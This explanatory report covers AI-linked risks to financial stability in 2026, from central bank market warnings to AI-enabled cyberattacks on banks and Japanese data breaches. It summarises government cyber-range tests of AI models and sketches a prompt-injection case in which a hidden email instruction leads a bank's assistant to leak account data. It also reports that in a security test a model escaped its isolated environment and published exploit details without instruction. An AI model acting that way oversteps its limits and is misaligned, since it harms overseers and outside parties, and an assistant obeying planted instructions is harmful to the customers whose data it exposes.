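The ECB has given reasons to expect less panic than in 2008. The American private credit market is about the same size in dollars as the subprime mortgage market was in 2006, but only about half as large relative to the economy, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. Private credit funds also borrow relatively little, and much of their funding is long-term. The withdrawals from some American credit funds in 2026 weaken this argument a little, because they came from investors who could regularly ask for their money back.

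Private credit funds can also run short of cash without a rush of withdrawals. The IMF notes that direct-lending funds have promised to lend money when borrowers ask for it. Suppose a fund has $2 billion in cash and has promised borrowers $5 billion. If nervous companies draw half of that at once, the fund must find $500 million by selling assets or borrowing. It might then refuse new loans to healthy companies.

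The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes actual market trouble after July 2026, when investors' expectations of AI earnings swung repeatedly, bond yields rose, and the conflict in the Middle East continued to disrupt energy supplies. Weaknesses in the financial system amplified some price movements, but spillovers between markets were limited. For instance, hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields when they cut positions funded by borrowing, but British government bonds continued to trade normally.

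The French episode supports one part of the Bank of Japan's warning, since funds did make a fall in bond prices worse. But the trouble did not spread far, and the Bank of Japan's scenario depends on it spreading from American technology shares to Japanese securities. A much larger fall in AI shares could still spread that way. The Bank of England warned that "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" financing had made such a spread more likely.

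### What the Federal Reserve's survey measures

In September and October 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks worried them over the next 12 to 18 months. AI was the most common answer, given by 20 of the 23 (87%), up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring.

The increase is large even for such a small survey. But the survey measures what people in finance worry about, not how likely an AI crash is, and the Federal Reserve stressed that the answers were not its own view. The AI category is also very broad, since some respondents worried about share prices or complex financing and others about AI-driven cyberattacks. Only 52% named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, and 48% named higher long-term interest rates.

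Professional investors also read the IMF's warnings and the same financial news, so their answers may partly repeat official concerns and are poor evidence that those concerns are correct. Their answers have also changed quickly since the spring, when geopolitics and an oil shock were also among the most common, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May.

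### Agreement, differences and shared sources

The authorities agree that an AI disappointment would do the most harm if it coincided with other weaknesses. According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), the IMF thinks the three main risks it identified would not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves, but could threaten the whole system if high debt and other weaknesses amplified them. The Bank of Japan built its combined scenario on similar reasoning.

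The authorities see different weak points, mostly because their financial systems differ. The ECB worries about insurers and pension funds, the Bank of England about hedge funds that borrow to trade government bonds, and the Bank of Japan about foreign funds that might sell Japanese securities.

The authorities differ more on remedies. The Bank of Japan asks banks to watch share prices and maintain the quality of their loans. The IMF recommends limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including special capital requirements and lending caps for banks that lend to these sectors. The FSB has made AI one of its priorities for 2027 but will not publish its work plan until early that year.

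These warnings come from connected institutions, so they are not six separate confirmations. The IMF, the ECB and the central banks of the United States, Britain and Japan all belong to the FSB. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB, and its secretariat works inside the BIS. In mid-November the FSB warned that a large shock could expose several weaknesses at once. Nine days later the Bank of England warned that multiple vulnerabilities could "crystallise simultaneously". Officials at these institutions meet regularly and may well have reached the same conclusion together.

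The Bank of Japan also works with other Asia-Pacific central banks through EMEAP, their regional group. On 30 September, three weeks before its own report, the Bank released *AIに関するEMEAPノート* (2026), the group's note on what AI means for the economy, financial stability and central banks' work. This cooperation helps officials learn from one another, but it also makes their views harder to treat as independent.

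Their data overlap too, because the American and European totals for off-balance-sheet commitments cover mostly the same companies. An error in how those companies report their obligations could affect both totals. The IMF's global stress test, the ECB's private credit simulation and the Federal Reserve's figures on American banks provide the most independent evidence, because each uses data on different institutions. However, the stress test and the simulation depend on assumptions about how investors would behave in a hypothetical crisis.

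The authorities also share some incentives. Officials will have to explain themselves if they miss a crash, and they lose little by giving a false alarm. But they have good reason to sound confident about banks, since public doubt could start a run. They would therefore probably warn about markets and reassure people about banks even if the evidence for both messages were somewhat weaker.

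## How AI changes cyberattacks on banks: tests and analyses

Alongside its market warning, the Bank of Japan said in October 2026 that cyber threats to the financial system were growing. It had explained AI's part in these threats in May, in a joint request to financial firms signed by Executive Director Kamiyama and four senior FSA officials. They wrote that AI was making attacks dramatically faster and larger, and they expected frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to improve quickly at finding and fixing software flaws.

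The request cited a more reassuring view from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the spring, the institute could not say whether such models could defeat well-defended systems. But in December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is stronger evidence that attacks are becoming cheap than that they would succeed against a well-run bank.

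### How an attack on one firm spreads

Finance Minister Katayama said in April that the authorities worry more about cyberattacks on banks than on most other companies because financial firms are closely connected and process transactions in real time. An attack on one firm can immediately affect markets or make people doubt whether other firms are sound, according to the FSA's *アクセスFSA 2026年５月号* (2026).

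In a hypothetical example, 20 regional banks all run their accounts and payments on one supplier's software. Each has ¥3 trillion in deposits, and sends and receives about ¥100 billion in payments a day. Criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in the software, and on the day before payday they break into three of the banks.

Those three banks can no longer send payments. Money still comes in, so it builds up in their accounts while other banks do not receive the ¥300 billion they expected. The other banks can borrow to cover the gap or delay their own payments, but delaying payments leaves someone else short. Companies that bank with the three cannot pay their staff.

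The other 17 banks use the same software and do not know whether the criminals are inside their systems too, so their managers disconnect until the supplier has a fix. The criminals have broken into three banks, but all 20 have stopped sending payments, and the daily shortfall could approach ¥2 trillion. The supplier's engineers have to help 20 customers at once.

Customers then lose confidence because they cannot see their balances and a rumour spreads that the criminals have altered the records. Institutions that normally lend to these banks overnight stop lending to all 20 because they cannot tell which banks' accounts are reliable, and even a bank with good loans cannot quickly prove that they are good.

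On the fourth day the systems come back, and customers at one bank move a fifth of its deposits elsewhere. The bank has ¥120 billion of spare cash and must raise another ¥480 billion. If its bonds sell for 90% of what it paid for them, it has to sell bonds that cost about ¥533 billion and lose ¥53 billion. If it started with ¥150 billion of capital, it would lose more than a third of it. If customers had moved only 5% of deposits, the loss would have been about ¥3 billion.

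The Bank of Japan could stop this last step by lending to the bank against its bonds so that the bank would not have to sell them, though the loan would not restart the payment software. Deposit insurance also gives most households little reason to withdraw their deposits.

Past outages support the early part of this story, disruption to markets, better than the end, a run on banks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), IMF staff cite the failure of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a technical problem in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023. Both disrupted important markets, but neither was an attack and neither led to a run on banks. A technical fault that lasts a few hours is much less alarming than an outage in which criminals may still be inside the system.

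### The April and December tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with a survey of the network, and would take a person about 20 hours, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

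Models released at the end of 2025 completed an average of about 11 of this range's 32 steps (34%). In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete all 32 without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from public release because of its cyber abilities. The network was small and weakly defended, so officials could still distinguish it from well-defended systems in the spring and summer.

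The institute then used a much harder network and reported the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | The institute's hardest, with strengthened security |
| Result | First model to complete the attack without human help | Both took over the network without human help in every completed run |
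| Earlier models | Late-2025 models completed about a third of the steps | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded |

In the December test, the institute had not planted a way to break in, so the models had to do original security research to find one. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute said the result supports the "Critical" rating OpenAI gave both models for their cyber abilities.

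Tests of AI models' hacking skills can quickly become outdated. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of security problems, so that test can no longer distinguish it from a better model. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, it scored 84%, against 15.2% for the previous leader. Adrian and colleagues count the short useful life of tests among the difficulties for supervisors, who may be relying on one that was informative a few months earlier but no longer is.

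Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do these things, and that the abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This makes it harder to treat the danger as a problem with one restricted model, because any developer that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at cyberattacks, even unintentionally. The ESRB thinks a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could presumably do even better.

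### Would a real bank hold out?

The December test was easier for the models than an attack on a bank in three ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with an attack. Nobody was watching the network and trying to remove the intruder. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended.

Criminals who use a commercial AI service have to get around the model's safeguards and avoid the provider's monitoring. If they download a model and run it on their own computers, they can remove its safeguards, although the model may be less capable.

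The extra access is harder to assess. Getting a first foothold in a bank can be the most difficult part of an attack, and the error made the test less informative about that part. But criminals often get their foothold by buying or stealing an employee's password, which doesn't require advanced AI.

The absence of defenders is probably the largest difference. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a bank's security team has a 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19%. With a 10% chance of noticing each step, it falls to about 3%. Even poor monitoring can therefore stop a long attack if someone acts on the alarm.

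This calculation assumes that defenders get a fresh chance to notice the attack at each step, which may overstate their chances. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that most of the attacks it detected involved no malicious software. The intruders used authorised routes and looked much like ordinary employees. If the chance of noticing each step fell to 1%, about 72% of 32-step attacks would go unnoticed. CrowdStrike also found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others in the network, so an alarm is of little use if an analyst doesn't read it until the next morning.

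The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded earlier in 2026 that tests did not yet show that frontier models could reliably compromise well-defended targets, according to UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. In the December test, models did reliably compromise a hardened network. But the test did not include the staff and monitoring systems that would respond to an attack on a well-defended bank, so the committee's caution still applies to banks with those defences.

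An attacker who controls a bank's company network does not necessarily control its money. Banks can separate their payment systems from office computers, require two people to approve large transfers and keep backup copies that an intruder cannot reach. A simulated company network is a poor guide to how well these safeguards work. Real banks also have far more systems than a test network, including old ones that few employees fully understand. The extra systems make a bank's network harder to navigate but also give an attacker more ways to break in.

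The low cost may matter more than the success rate. At $168 each, attempts on 1,000 companies would cost $168,000. If only five succeeded, each break-in would have cost $33,600. A real attempt could cost considerably more than a simulated one, but criminals can often demand ransoms far larger than the cost of a break-in. A model that could find the few badly defended banks at low cost would therefore be useful to them even if it could not break into a well-defended one.

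### Faster attacks on more targets

This is close to the main argument of Adrian and colleagues, who think the danger to financial stability comes less from new kinds of attack than from familiar ones on a larger scale. Banks use the same operating systems, cloud services, open-source software and payment networks. If AI helps attackers find a flaw in one of these, they can use it against many institutions before any has repaired it. Incidents that would once have happened separately could then happen on the same day.

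The Bank of Japan has also tried to explain the change in scale to ordinary companies. *AIは｢システムの裏口｣を狙う* (石井, 2026) draws on advice from the Bank and OpenAI, and covers how companies can protect themselves now that one person can target dozens of them at once.

When a software company publishes a patch, which is a correction for a flaw, its customers need time to test and install it, and attackers need time to work out how to use the flaw. The ESRB thinks AI is reducing the time customers have before attackers can use the flaw from weeks to hours, partly because models can study a patch and work out which flaw it corrects.

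If a bank needs ten days to test and install a patch, it finishes before attackers who need three weeks to develop a working attack, but it is exposed for nine days if they need only one. If critical patches also arrived every week instead of every month, the bank would always have at least one known, unpatched vulnerability in its systems.

A bank could install patches without testing them, but a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can. Banks test carefully because customers and regulators expect their systems to keep running. The ESRB points out that the rules protecting this stability also slow the response to an attack. It concludes that attackers have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and that no fully effective framework exists for reducing the risk.

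Smaller institutions will probably find this hardest because much of the cost of security is fixed. A security team that costs ¥300 million a year would take up 10% of a small lender's ¥3 billion budget, but only 0.03% of a large group's ¥1 trillion budget. The small lender may also share a payment network with the large group. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) makes a similar point about countries, noting that if flaws go unrepaired in large parts of the international network, attacks could spread from there to the rest.

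By the end of August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey had written to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for severe scenarios in which several firms fail at the same time or a technology they share fails.

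Cyberattacks may not be the largest risk, even if Bailey is right that they are the "most immediate". A collapse in AI-linked shares could destroy far more wealth than a week without payments at 20 banks. But investors would first have to lose faith in AI profits, and nobody knows when or whether they will, whereas attackers already have much of what they need. Bailey's ranking is a reasonable guide to what banks should work on first, but not an estimate of how likely a crisis is.

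In July 2026, the ECB wrote to the chief executives of eurozone banks and gave them four months to plan for AI-enabled attacks, starting with systems exposed to the internet, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). The ECB warned that such attacks could disrupt payments and undermine confidence in the financial system.

All these institutions rely on the same few pieces of evidence. The IMF staff, the ESRB, the Bank of England's committee and the Japanese authorities all refer to the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and several also use what Anthropic has published about Mythos Preview. Their agreement about what the models can do therefore adds little to the evidence from the tests themselves. They contribute most by explaining how an attack would spread through the financial system, which they know well, but these explanations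 still rest largely on reasoning. The ESRB, for instance, says its scenarios, which range from a local incident to a breakdown of the whole system, are illustrations and imply no probability.

AI models can also pose a risk when no criminal is using them. In one security test, Mythos Preview escaped its isolated environment, reached the internet, emailed a researcher and, without being told to, posted details of how to exploit a flaw on public websites. Martin reports that cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute have led to models acting against outside systems without permission. Nothing suggests that these incidents endangered a bank, but they do mean that organisations testing AI for defence need to contain it carefully.

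### Can defenders find the flaws first?

An AI model that can find software flaws for criminals can also find them for the companies that wrote the software. Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and more than a million automated tests had missed it. Criminals could have found these flaws too, so repairing them improves security.

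Defenders have some advantages. A software company has its own source code and can search it for flaws before selling the product. It can also repair a flaw once for all its customers, so defence benefits from scale as well. If models eventually find most of the serious flaws in widely used software, and developers check new code just as thoroughly, attackers could have fewer serious flaws to exploit than they had before AI.

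Two BIS papers discuss how frontier AI could help defenders as well as attackers. *When machines attack* (2026) calls it a game changer for attackers but also describes "significant defensive opportunities", such as finding flaws and detecting threats faster. The bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (2026) recommends that institutions quickly adopt frontier models to review and fix their code, but warns that the costs may favour attackers.

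Finding a flaw is only the start of the defender's work. According to UK Finance, Anthropic identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, in 281 projects. Some of the others may have been false alarms, but people have to check each one, report the real flaws to the software's maintainers and wait for a repair. Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, who may be volunteers. Once they repair a flaw, every bank still has to install the fix.

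Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The defenders' model finds 80 of them, and the attackers' model, in an unrelated search, finds ten. If the defenders have repaired all 80, the attackers should still be able to use only about two of their ten. If the defenders have repaired just 30 so far, the attackers should still be able to use about seven. The defenders' model finds the same 80 flaws in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the speed of repair.

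The risk is greatest for old systems. Banks often depend on software written decades ago, sometimes in programming languages that few people still know. The obscurity of those languages used to offer a little protection, because few criminals knew them either. Adrian and colleagues warn that this protection is disappearing because AI models can read such code, while the systems remain hard to repair.

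Defenders also need access to good models. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, began mainly with American institutions. It later expanded to some in the EU, but the ESRB reported that by July 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn access, citing American export controls. Attackers can ignore such rules. Japanese banks also depend on foreign developers, so an American government decision could change their ability to defend themselves with the best models.

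Incentives may also slow repairs. In the case of the 20 regional banks, break-ins at three stopped payments at 17 others. A bank deciding how much to spend on security has good reason to consider its own losses, but much less to consider those of other banks. Adrian and colleagues therefore see a need for public intervention and recommend measures that would help even if attackers got in, such as limiting how far a break-in can spread and restoring systems quickly.

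On present evidence, attackers probably have the advantage, but it may not last. The ESRB expects defences to improve in the long run. Banks can also shorten their own delays without waiting for a better AI model, for example by deciding in advance who may approve an urgent patch.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are a different kind of problem from the mistakes in particular programs that patches deal with.

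Banks use cryptography mainly to keep information secret and to verify messages. Encryption protects information such as a password on its way from a customer's phone to the bank. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, so a bank can trust a payment instruction or a software update. Customers would lose their privacy if attackers could read encrypted messages. Forged signatures would threaten payments more directly, because attackers might be able to send instructions that looked genuine.

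The companies have not said which algorithms are affected and are keeping their methods secret. They told the American government first, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and that the affected algorithms are in use, but also saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

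A bank therefore has no reason to shut down its payment systems, but it cannot yet tell which of them might be vulnerable. It can move sooner to the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and which the two companies say are unaffected. Both companies have brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027. The FSA's *金融分野におけるITレジリエンスに関する分析レポートの概要* (2026), published in July, had already covered the subject for Japanese banks in a column on making this change.

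The change will take a bank much longer than installing a patch. The bank first has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including cash machines, payment cards, backup archives and equipment from outside suppliers. Then it has to coordinate with other institutions, because both ends of a connection must support the same method. Some information needs protection before this work is finished, because an attacker can copy encrypted records today and keep them until a way to read them becomes available. New cryptography would not protect copies already taken.

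## Cyber incidents and bank preparedness in Japan

In the first 16 days of October 2026, companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Attackers also obtained data on Japanese banks' customers, mostly by breaking into the banks' suppliers. AI probably helped some of the attackers, but the public evidence does not show how many.

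Supervisors had already found weaknesses at Japanese financial firms that criminals could exploit with or without AI. They have asked the firms to fix these weaknesses, but the requests are much better documented than any improvements.

### The rise in reported break-ins

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. In late October it released preliminary figures for the first time. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (Jiji Press, 2026) lists 212 reports in July, 235 in August and 303 in September. The daily average was about ten in September and about 52 in October.

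The rise began before October. Companies sent 1,264 reports from April to September, slightly more than the 1,256 they sent in the whole previous fiscal year. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) puts the total from 1 April to 16 October at 2,094.

The breaches since April exposed about 260 million personal records, roughly twice Japan's population. The total can exceed the population because it counts a person again each time a breach affects them. Of the 830 October breaches, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people and 22 affected a million or more.

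These figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so they are only indirect evidence about banks. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) noted that the actual scale could therefore be even larger.

The regulator also counts reports, which can rise faster than break-ins. If criminals break into one supplier that serves 300 companies, all 300 may have to file a report. At September's pace, companies would have filed about 160 reports in 16 days, but in October they filed roughly 670 more than that. Two break-ins at suppliers of this size would account for most of the difference. Some companies may also have read about the other breaches, checked their own systems and found an older breach. The figures are therefore good evidence that many more companies were affected, but weaker evidence that criminals carried out five times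 as many attacks.

### Attacks on financial firms

Several Japanese financial firms reported breaches that autumn.

| Firm | Reported in 2026 | Data involved | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Life Insurance | 28 October | Possible leak of personal data | The firm's website or other systems |
| MUFG Bank | November | About 6.5 million customer records | KARTE, a marketing tool |
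| SMBC | November | Customer records | KARTE |
| Rakuten Securities | November | Data breach | Not established |
| Bank of Kyoto | 2 December | 10,638 loan applicants | NTT Data's loan platform |

Allen (2026), in *A Wave of Data Leaks in Japan*, linked a break-in at KARTE that affected hundreds of companies to leaks at businesses including an online fashion shop and SMBC, one of Japan's largest banks. The MUFG figure comes from a post on the less reliable Investment Watch Blog, *Japan's largest bank leaks 6.5 million customer records* (Mark, 2026), which reported that the bank had confirmed it. Nippon.com reported the Rakuten case in *Rakuten Securities Rushes to Cope with Data Breach* (2026).

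The Bank of Kyoto announced a data leak on a Wednesday, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Bank of Kyoto hit by massive data breach* (2026). Its supplier NTT Data had noticed suspicious access two days earlier and then confirmed that names, addresses, phone numbers and loan application details had leaked, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data reports data breach affecting 10,638 Kyoto Bank loan applicants*.

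At least three of the five firms therefore lost data through a supplier. Even a bank that protects its accounts well can lose customer records it has passed to a marketing tool.

Leaked data can also help criminals steal money later. The FSA's *金融分野におけるITレジリエンスに関する分析レポート* (2026), its July report on how well financial firms' computer systems withstand failures and attacks, describes voice phishing. A caller claims to be from the victim's bank and asks for an email address. The criminals email a link to a fake banking site, keep the victim on the phone while the victim types in a password, and then use the password to transfer the victim's money. A caller who knew the victim had just applied for a loan would be much more convincing.

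Internet banking fraud costs more than most data leaks. Criminals made about ¥10.4 billion of fraudulent transfers in 2025, around 1.2 times the 2024 total, and about 90% of the cases involved phishing.

In early November, a system failure also disrupted cash machines and internet banking at 128 cooperative lenders, Sari (2026) reported in *128 Bank di Jepang Mendadak Lumpuh*. All services were working again by Friday night. In the article's title, Sari asks whether a cyberattack was to blame.

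An ordinary fault would be the better guess unless investigators find signs of an attack. Financial firms of all kinds reported about 1,600 system failures to the FSA in the year to March 2026. Of the roughly 1,500 that firms had classified, 39.2% were software faults and 29.3% were management or human error. Another 8.2%, or roughly 120, were unauthorised access or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. But these figures end six months before the October surge, and attacks may have become more common since.

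### How much of this was AI?

Press reports differ in how confidently they link the Japanese attacks to AI. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) referred to "AI-powered cyberattacks". Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) reported only that attackers "are believed to have begun to use" AI. Nippon.com Staff wrote that AI is "thought" to have helped with many of the breaches.

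AI's involvement is hard to establish. Investigators can see which commands an intruder ran, but a person and a model may run the same ones. The provider of a commercial AI service may have records of the intruder's use, but there may be no outside record if the intruder ran an open model on a private computer.

Another possible cause in the same weeks was a set of security flaws that researchers had discovered in a popular programming language. Allen reports that several Japanese sites restricted their services as a precaution. Such flaws attract attackers with or without AI, although a model could help them exploit the flaws sooner.

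The clearest official judgement comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

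The British rise began at about the same time as the steepest part of the Japanese rise, so AI probably contributed in Japan too. This does not help estimate how many of the 830 reports were due to AI.

The best official evidence on attacks against Japanese bank customers concerns the voice phishing cases. The FSA lists more convincing AI-generated voices among the causes of these cases, but does not identify specific calls in which criminals used them.

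### When the AI tool belongs to the victim

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

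The security executive Ori Segal disputed how much AI had mattered, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that Binance's hijacked tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI.

An earlier case supports Segal's view. In December 2024, Japanese police blamed the same group for stealing Bitcoin from a Japanese exchange. The attackers deceived an employee of the company that supplied the exchange's wallet software, impersonated that employee and altered a genuine transaction request. The FSA's account of the theft doesn't mention AI, so the group evidently already had much of the necessary skill.

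Criminals can use AI to attack a bank whether or not it uses AI itself, but a bank's own AI tools give them another possible way in. Suppose a bank has an assistant that reads incoming email and can look up customer accounts. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to reply with account details. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attacker gets the data without finding a flaw in the bank's other software. The bank could prevent this by denying the assistant access to accounts, or by requiring an employee to approve each reply. AI tools can also cause harm without an attack, for instance by giving a customer wrong information about a loan.

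Japanese financial firms have adopted AI quickly. The Bank of Japan studied their use of generative AI and management of its risks in *金融機関における生成AIの利用状況とリスク管理*, a supplement to the Financial System Report published in August 2026. According to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI*, the bank surveyed 150 institutions and found that about 80% were using generative AI and more than 90% were using or trying it. Most considered the technology usable but in need of improvement.

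These percentages are a poor measure of danger. A bank counts as a user whether its staff summarise documents with a chatbot or it lets an AI agent handle customer data, but a hijacked agent could do far more damage.

Supervisors want firms to adopt AI as well as protect themselves from it. The FSA's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), a discussion paper published in March, is meant to promote the sound use of AI in finance. In October the Financial Stability Board completed a report on sound practices for responsible AI adoption, and the Bank of Japan published a notice of it on the 16th. These practices are guidance for firms that adopt AI, so they are more relevant to a case like Binance's than to attacks by criminals who use their own models. The board cannot order a Japanese bank to follow them, and by early December it was too soon to tell whether they prevent incidents.

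On 27 October, four days after its financial stability warning, the Bank of Japan announced a seminar on security strategy in the age of AI agents. A seminar can spread knowledge, especially to firms with few specialists, but holding one does not show that their systems have become safer.

### What inspectors found

The FSA's July report describes weaknesses that supervisors found at financial firms after issuing cybersecurity guidelines in October 2024. It does not give the number of firms with each weakness, so it is better evidence of which weaknesses exist than of how common they are.

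Some firms had incomplete lists of their hardware and software. This matters most when a supplier releases a patch. If a bank lists only 40 of the 45 servers that run the faulty software, its staff might patch those 40 on the first day and report that they have finished, though an attacker could still get in through any of the other five.

Other firms assessed their risks once a year and did not add problems they found between assessments. Some left out every system without a direct internet connection. Inspectors also found firms that knew of serious flaws in important internal systems but had not fixed them, apparently because they relied too much on keeping intruders out of the network. An intruder who got in through an employee's computer could have used those flaws to reach more important systems.

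Recovery plans also had gaps. Some covered only the first response to an attack, not restoring services. Some firms had not properly considered keeping backups that attackers could not alter, or that were separate from their main network. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. If it encrypts the backups too, the bank may have no clean copy to restore.

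Several firms checked their suppliers with yes-or-no questionnaires and did not ask for evidence. This method can miss weaknesses that attackers exploit. In one of the year's ransomware cases, attackers entered an insurer's supplier through a flaw in a network device and then switched off the supplier's security software. If the insurer had asked whether the supplier had security software, the supplier could truthfully have answered yes.

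The FSA commissioned a study of how banks and insurers in the United States, Europe and Britain handle this problem. These firms typically classed between 1% and 10% of their suppliers as critical and examined those more closely, sometimes visiting them. They considered both the importance of a supplier's service and the information it holds. By that standard, a marketing tool with millions of customer records should receive close attention, even if the bank could easily operate without it.

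Most of these failings are in basic security and predate the autumn surge. If the British agency is right that good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, fixing these failings should help considerably, even against attackers with better models.

### Large banks, small banks and shared systems

Large financial firms have more specialists but also more to protect. Their departments may not coordinate well, and overseas branches sometimes run their own technology with their own budgets.

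Attackers broke into an overseas branch of one major bank through a subcontractor's remote-access tool, which had a weak password. They then used the branch's server to search for openings at the bank's other offices in Japan and abroad. The bank responded late, partly because it was not well prepared to handle enquiries from its overseas offices.

Small firms are more likely to lack people and money. At one cooperative lender, attackers used a flaw in a firewall to reach a file server, encrypted the data and demanded a ransom. The server was so old that its maker no longer supported it, and the lender had not restricted which computers could connect to it.

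The FSA also surveyed and interviewed "some" regional banks during the year to June 2026. It does not say how many, but the percentages it reports are all multiples of one-eighteenth, so there were probably 18. The FSA warns that the sample does not represent all regional banks.

About 94% of these banks had difficulty finding or training highly specialised technology staff, and 89% reported that their systems staff were ageing. In describing their technology strategy, 56% named generative AI and the use of data as priorities, while only 22% named cybersecurity. This suggests that new uses of AI were getting more of managers' attention, but it doesn't prove that banks neglected security, since they may pay for it without calling it a strategic priority.

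A separate industry survey of nearly all regional banks found that 59 of 98 had hired three or fewer experienced technology workers over three years. The average was 5.4 per bank, and only some of those hires would have worked on security.

Regional banks usually deal with this shortage by sharing systems. More than 90% of them use shared centres, which run their account systems and other important software. The FSA's percentages are consistent with only about 13 centres, each serving roughly seven banks on average. Vendors run 46% of the centres, and lead banks run another 31%.

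A shared centre can afford specialists that a single small bank could not. Some of the banks that use these centres have set up a joint organisation to buy security services and train staff. But they told the FSA that a fault at the centre could affect many banks, and that their own employees were losing the skills to understand the systems. A bank with few employees who understand its systems may struggle to question its vendor or decide what to do in an emergency.

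Suppose 20 banks run their own systems, and each has a 5% chance of a serious outage in any year. On average, one bank a year has an outage, and it is almost impossible for all 20 to fail together by coincidence. If they move to a shared centre with a 2% chance of an outage each year, the average falls to 0.4 bank outages a year. A typical customer then faces fewer outages, but about once in 50 years an outage stops all 20 banks on the same day.

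That one day could matter more for financial stability than the lower average, because customers and companies would have fewer other banks to turn to. Sharing can also expose a bank to attacks on companies it does no business with. In one case, attackers flooded another customer of a cloud service with traffic, and a regional bank using the same service lost its internet banking for a long time.

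### What the authorities asked for

The public-private meeting of 24 April 2026 led to a working group on 14 May and to the nine-part joint request by the FSA and the Bank of Japan on 22 May. The authorities asked chief executives to take charge of the response to frontier AI, and firms to decide which services, such as internet banking, to protect first. They also asked firms to replace unsupported products, apply overdue patches, consider assigning more people to the work, and check that their vendors would install urgent patches at night and on holidays.

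The request allowed firms to shorten patch testing where reasonable, which reduces the delay that attackers exploit. Firms that could not install a patch were to use other protection, such as separating networks or requiring a second proof of identity from staff with special access. 柏村 likewise argued that banks should focus on responding faster, since they could not expect to stop every AI attack.

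These are sensible measures, but the FSA's July report repeats the request without showing how many firms had complied. The surge in other industries during October does not show whether the request worked either, because the request went to financial firms.

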